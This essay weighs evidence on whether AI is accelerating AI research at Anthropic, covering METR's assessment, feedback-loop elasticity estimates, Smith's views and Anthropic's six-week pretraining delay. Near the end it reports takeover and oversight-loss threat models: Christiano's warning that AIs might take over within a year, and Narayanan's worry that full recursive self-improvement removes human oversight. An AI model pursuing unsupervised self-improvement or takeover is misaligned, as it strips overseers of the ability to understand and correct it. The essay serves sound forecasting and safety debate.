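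In July, Kwa (2026) used the eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code to estimate how much AI was speeding up research. If coding once took half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, output per researcher would rise by the square root of eight, or about 2.8-fold. Research also depends on computing power, so Kwa used a formula from AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that raises labour to the power of 0.55. Research as a whole would then speed up by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8-fold.

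Kwa's estimate is close to METR's figure and doesn't use benchmark scores. But it assumes that a line of code accomplishes as much as it used to. If AI uses 1.8 times as many lines to get the same result, Kwa's more cautious model gives a gain of about twofold per researcher, and research as a whole speeds up only 1.4- or 1.5-fold.

Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is less than half and identifies experimental compute as the missing factor. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more chips for experiments too. If those chips increase in proportion to the researchers' productivity, Greenblatt's formula attributes 55% of the resulting speed-up to labour and 45% to chips. AI's share is then 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%, which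 is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion.

This correction may not matter much for safety, since the models improve just as fast either way. But it matters a lot for Naam's argument, because chips are an outside input, and a loop that requires ever more of them isn't self-sustaining unless the revenue from better models pays for them.

nostalgebraist suspects that AI had little to do with it. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were still poor at the time. Anthropic may just have reaped the same one-time gain later.

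This is the sceptics' best argument, in part because OpenAI kept up its faster pace without much help from agents at first. METR's account is compatible with some of it, since METR also thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. METR and the sceptics disagree about what was driving progress by October 2026, and METR's reasons for attributing it to AI are among the material Anthropic redacted.

The timing of the change is also uncertain. dprkay refitted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a rate about 1.6 or 1.7 times the old one also matches the data well. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump came partly from a larger class of model, in which case the pace might fall back. Newer internal models make that less likely, since adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. dprkay guesses that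 progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace. If so, the rate is still rising, which would be worse for Naam's argument than a single doubling.

### Does a doubled pace mean a runaway?

A lab that has just doubled its pace of progress could keep accelerating or could be about to slow down. The table shows what would happen next if the number of staff and chips stopped growing. It starts with algorithmic efficiency growing at twice its old rate, and measures each year's progress by how many years it would have taken at that old rate.

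| Total elasticity | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 9.4 |

All three labs start at the same speed, so you can't tell them apart by measuring that speed once. By the second year, the lab with an elasticity of 0.6 is slower than it was before the doubling. Only a lab with an elasticity above one keeps getting faster on fixed inputs.

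Anthropic's inputs are still growing, which allows even a weak loop to produce a lasting increase in pace. Suppose that growth in staff and chips would by itself bring one unit of progress a year, and that the three links of the loop multiply to 0.5. That unit of progress improves the AIs that help with research, which brings another half unit, which brings another quarter, and so on:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2.

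A loop with half the strength needed for progress to keep speeding up would permanently double the pace, as long as staff and chips keep growing at the old rate. At a strength of 0.9, the pace would settle at ten times its old level. At 1, the series becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which has no finite total, so progress keeps speeding up.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the strength of Anthropic's loop. If the pace rose 1.9-fold and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old one. The loop's strength is then 1 − 1.18/1.9, or about 0.38, which is 2.6 times too weak. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, or if AI caused only half of the 1.9-fold increase, the loop is a little over four times too weak.

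Naam estimated that the loop is five to ten times too weak to reach the threshold, which implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 and would raise the pace of progress by only 11 to 25%. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a strength of 0.6, which would make progress 2.5 times as fast. METR's central figures fall between the two. They suggest that Naam was right to put the loop below the threshold but underestimated its strength.

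This method can't rule out a stronger loop, though, because it assumes that the pace has already settled. If the loop were above the threshold, the pace would keep rising after it doubled, but the calculation would still give a number below one. The method could also overestimate the loop, because if AI's help arrived suddenly, part of the faster pace may be a temporary burst.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why the burst might fade. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Suppose training compute and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress. If overall progress doubles while training compute grows as before, algorithms must be improving three times as fast. Researchers also need experiments, so if labour accounts for half of research, it must have sped up by about three squared, or ninefold. Allowing for uncertainty,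 Cotra puts the initial gain at four- to ninefold.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the gain may now be about tenfold, which is roughly what Anthropic's staff reported in polls but far above Kwa's July estimate of about 2.5-fold.

Even a tenfold gain would not put the loop above the threshold under the central assumptions of Cunningham and colleagues. If the whole gain came during a year in which Anthropic's index rose 29 points, it was equivalent to about 8% more labour from researchers per point. With labour as half of research, that is about 4% more research effort per point, compared with the 15% required to reach the threshold. This comparison assumes that points on Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's are similar in size, and an average over the year could hide a larger gain from the latest models.

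METR's finding therefore weakens Naam's broader case without refuting it. He can no longer point to a general absence of acceleration. Garicano and Imas also found that progress had sped up, even though each unit of progress took more resources. His remaining claim is that this acceleration depends on growing inputs, which nobody has tested by holding a frontier lab's staff and chips fixed.

### The case for a runaway in 2027

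Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, is far more alarmed. He thinks METR's report shows AI progress several months ahead of AI 2027, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He sees no clear bottleneck that would stop it. Cotra likewise writes that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds.

Mowshowitz and Naam can reach opposite verdicts on AI 2027 because they judge it on different measures. Mowshowitz looks at how much AI speeds up research, and Naam looks at the length of the tasks AI completes inside companies. A lab could be ahead of the scenario on the first measure and far behind on the second if AI helps most with the many short tasks in research.

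The case for 2027 has some support beyond METR's headline number. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data has Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and possibly doing nearly all of it by the end of the year. METR's interviewees described "signs of life" in more autonomous work, although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. The acceleration also surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, about what Naam's weak loop would produce.

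But the extrapolation holds only if the pace keeps rising after it has doubled. METR's main analysis fits one straight line before October 2025 and a steeper one after it, and a single increase can't show that more will follow. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but this finding is hard to assess because Anthropic redacted the details. Mowshowitz himself acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong, that bottlenecks could appear or that labs could choose to stop.

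### Capabilities are getting harder to measure

Telling whether the pace keeps rising requires good measurements, which are becoming scarcer. According to METR's assessment, Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already score close to the maximum. On 20 November, METR published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's time-horizon suite.

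Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of the results. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

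Designing a useful evaluation is similar to choosing a research direction, so this result supports Naam's view that benchmarks make AI look better at research than it is. It also limits what METR's finding about Anthropic can establish, because the AECI covers tasks whose answers a computer can check. If progress on judgement is slower, a doubling of the index could overstate how much closer Anthropic has come to automating its research.

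Another problem with the time horizon is that some tenfold increases are much easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that tasks taking a person 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, but that beyond that range, longer tasks get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

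This makes Naam's ratios look somewhat worse than they should. If OpenAI's internal tasks behave like METR's, the stretch from 12 minutes to 30 multiplies the gap by 2.5 but reflects very little difference in ability.

Fithian's result also means that a steady trend in time horizons can hide an acceleration. The horizon grew from 4 minutes to 40 between 2023 and 2024, mostly within the range where extra length hardly matters, and then to roughly 6 hours in 2025. The two gains look about equally fast on METR's chart, but the second was probably much harder to achieve.

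## Does it matter if there is no intelligence explosion?

Noah Smith, who published both of Naam's essays, has grown increasingly sceptical that people are having the right discussion about AI safety. In November, he said that almost every discussion of the subject he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether companies should slow down to stop it from causing an intelligence explosion.

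### Godlike by 2040 either way

Smith had already given a reason in September, in his preface to Naam's first essay:

1. AI is already superhuman in many respects.
2. It is improving so quickly that it will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all respects.
3. So "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike", whether or not there is an explosion in 2027.

Smith therefore doubts that the debate matters much in practice. This makes sense for safety, because an AI's danger depends largely on what it can do. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous whether it took ten years of steady progress or one year of rapid progress to develop.

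The effect of an explosion on Smith's picture depends on its size. Suppose AI makes three years' worth of progress in 2027, Davidson's most likely outcome, and then returns to its old pace. The AI that would otherwise have arrived at the start of 2040 then arrives at the start of 2038, which hardly affects Smith's point. If AI makes ten years' worth of progress in 2027, the same AI arrives at the start of 2031, and people have about four years to prepare for it instead of thirteen.

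Naam agrees with the first step. The contents list of his September essay begins with "Narrow Superintelligence Is Here Today", where narrow superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best people at a limited range of tasks. Smith, introducing Naam's October essay, says that Naam is not dismissive of the technology. But Smith's second step goes well beyond narrow superintelligence, and agents still struggle with real research tasks, which is a reason to doubt that "most or all" will come soon.

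The second step also assumes that progress continues at something like its present pace, which is hard to reconcile with a weak feedback loop. Labs have kept up the pace by spending much more each year, and they can't keep doing that until 2040. As an extreme case, suppose their budgets stopped growing now, while a dollar still bought a quarter more computing power each year. Training compute would grow 25% a year instead of more than quadrupling. With staff fixed and a return to research of 1, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow about 16% a year instead of tripling. Progress would settle at about a seventh of its present pace, so fourteen years would bring only as much progress as two years at today's rate.

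This is far too pessimistic as a forecast, because budgets will probably keep growing for several more years and AI's help with research may grow too. But it means that if Naam is right about the self-improvement loop, Smith can't take the AI of 2040 for granted.

### Why speed might still matter

Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that most claims about imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. Naam and Smith accept much of the view about direction, but the case against Smith is that speed matters too.

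*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes this case with a thought experiment in which all the discoveries and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happen in the ten years after 1925. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The speed-up matters because people don't think or learn any faster. The paper compares this to a century of technological change at the normal pace, with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

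The paper claims that people would struggle to make good decisions in such a decade, not that the decade would be worse than ordinary progress. Its argument needs only a tenfold acceleration, which doesn't require an intelligence explosion. A feedback loop with 90% of the strength needed to sustain itself could make AI progress ten times as fast, as long as the number of staff and chips kept growing. But the paper is about technology in general, which would probably speed up less than AI. Even so, the danger it describes could be real even if Naam is right that there will be no explosion.

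An older debate also suggests that avoiding an explosion may be little comfort. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the comparatively gradual takeoff that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected. He thought the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double within four years before it ever doubled within one. Even a four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year. He expected a gradual takeoff because a slightly worse version of any impressive technology usually comes first, which would at least give people weaker systems to learn from. But *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that after METR found AI progress at Anthropic had sped up, Christiano said that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

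Speed matters most when something goes wrong. If a lab takes three months to notice a hidden flaw in a model and three more to fix it, it will have built half a year of progress on top of the flaw at the old pace, or five years' worth at ten times that pace.

Faster progress also widens the capability gap between the leading developer and the rest. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that the leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a rival follows the same path three months behind and both move at ten times the old pace, the leader is ahead by two and a half years of progress at the old rate, about the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power between companies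 or countries. They add that political elites might use a temporary rise in their power to capture institutions that can't keep up.

This should matter to Naam in particular, because he regards concentrated power as the greatest risk from AI. That view makes it hard for him to agree with Smith that the question has little practical importance.

Faster AI could also help people respond faster. Amodei expects AI to be among the best defenses against other AI that people have built carelessly or use maliciously. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but argues that the speed of human thought and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before the acceleration begins.

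The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan worries more about AI autonomy than about speed. He doubts that Anthropic's data on automation point to an explosion, and he notes that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code without an explosion in output. People still have to do the work that nobody can specify as a task. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people chances to oversee the process. Full recursive self-improvement could remove those chances, so he thinks regulators should target it instead of limiting computing power. His concern would apply even to a self-improvement loop that couldn't keep accelerating, if nobody understood what the AIs in it were doing.

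### AI research can speed up without the economy

Smith treats AI capability as a single thing that keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues divide it into narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so AI research could accelerate while the broad capabilities lagged behind.

How fast broad capabilities grow depends on how much they gain from better algorithms:

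growth in broad capability = c₂ × growth in algorithmic efficiency,

where c₂ is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1% gain in efficiency, with training compute fixed. If the total elasticity of the research loop is 1.2, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes efficiency grow 58% faster. But if the same tenfold gain also halves c₂, broad capability ends up growing about 21% more slowly than before, since 1.58 × 0.5 is 0.79. AI research would be in a self-sustaining acceleration while progress in the rest of the economy slowed down.

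Cunningham and colleagues suggest that c₂ could fall if practical work needs data that labs don't have. They think a near-term acceleration is more likely to be in narrow capabilities, and expect it where a computer can check the answers, as in software, games and mathematics. AI might solve old mathematical puzzles and help find new materials while barely improving at messier work.

They call their clean division a strong simplification, and narrow progress could lead to broader abilities. An AI that was only trying to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. Such models could quickly become good at many kinds of work.

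A narrow acceleration would make Smith's second step less certain, because AI could become increasingly superhuman in some respects without becoming superhuman in most. It would also be harder to notice than the gradual takeoff Christiano described. The economy might look ordinary while AI research advanced rapidly, so a government watching growth and employment would get little warning.

Narrow progress would not necessarily be safe either. Software development is likely to speed up, including the development of software for breaking into computers. Some defensive work, such as finding and fixing security flaws, would speed up too, but safety research that depends on judgement might not. Models still do badly at designing evaluations, for instance, so AI could improve faster than people's ability to test it.

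### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, ten days after Smith's essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it has the aims and behaviour its developers intend). Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. According to Lotz, Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

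Amodei (2026) wants the AI industry to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's projection that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is probably this small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a training run that starts six weeks late can use algorithms that are about 13% more efficient. The company can also use the chips for other work in the meantime.

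The same group expects much more from waiting periods, during which a lab may not use a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14 days voluntarily.

| Measure | Median delay projected by the AI Futures Project |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
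| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

These projections are very uncertain, and the one for the longer waiting period generously assumes that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement in a model. But it makes sense that a waiting period would slow progress more than a single delay would, because it slows the feedback loop. It also sets a minimum length for each cycle of self-improvement, which rules out growth without limit in finite time.

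A waiting period has another advantage for anyone who can't decide between Naam and his opponents. A lab loses little by waiting to use new models if they add little to research. The more they add, the more the rule slows progress, but the danger it is meant to prevent is also greater then, so a slowdown is more useful.

In light of Smith's argument, the delay to pretraining looks better than the projection suggests. Anthropic said it aimed to hold the next model to a higher standard, and better security and alignment would be worth having at any speed of progress. If the extra six weeks achieve that, they are well worth delaying capabilities by two or three days. If they don't, the delay achieves almost nothing, because two or three days is too short for governments or the public to do anything useful.

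Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. That may be true of Anthropic's sales, since customers may have to wait longer for the new model. But if the AI Futures Project is right, Anthropic gives up very little of its capability lead. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would set it back more.

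Critics who expect an intelligence explosion want far more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence to influence other companies, which encourages them to race as well. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, because nobody is close to knowing how to align a superintelligent AI with high confidence. If that is right, even the steady progress Smith expects could be too fast.
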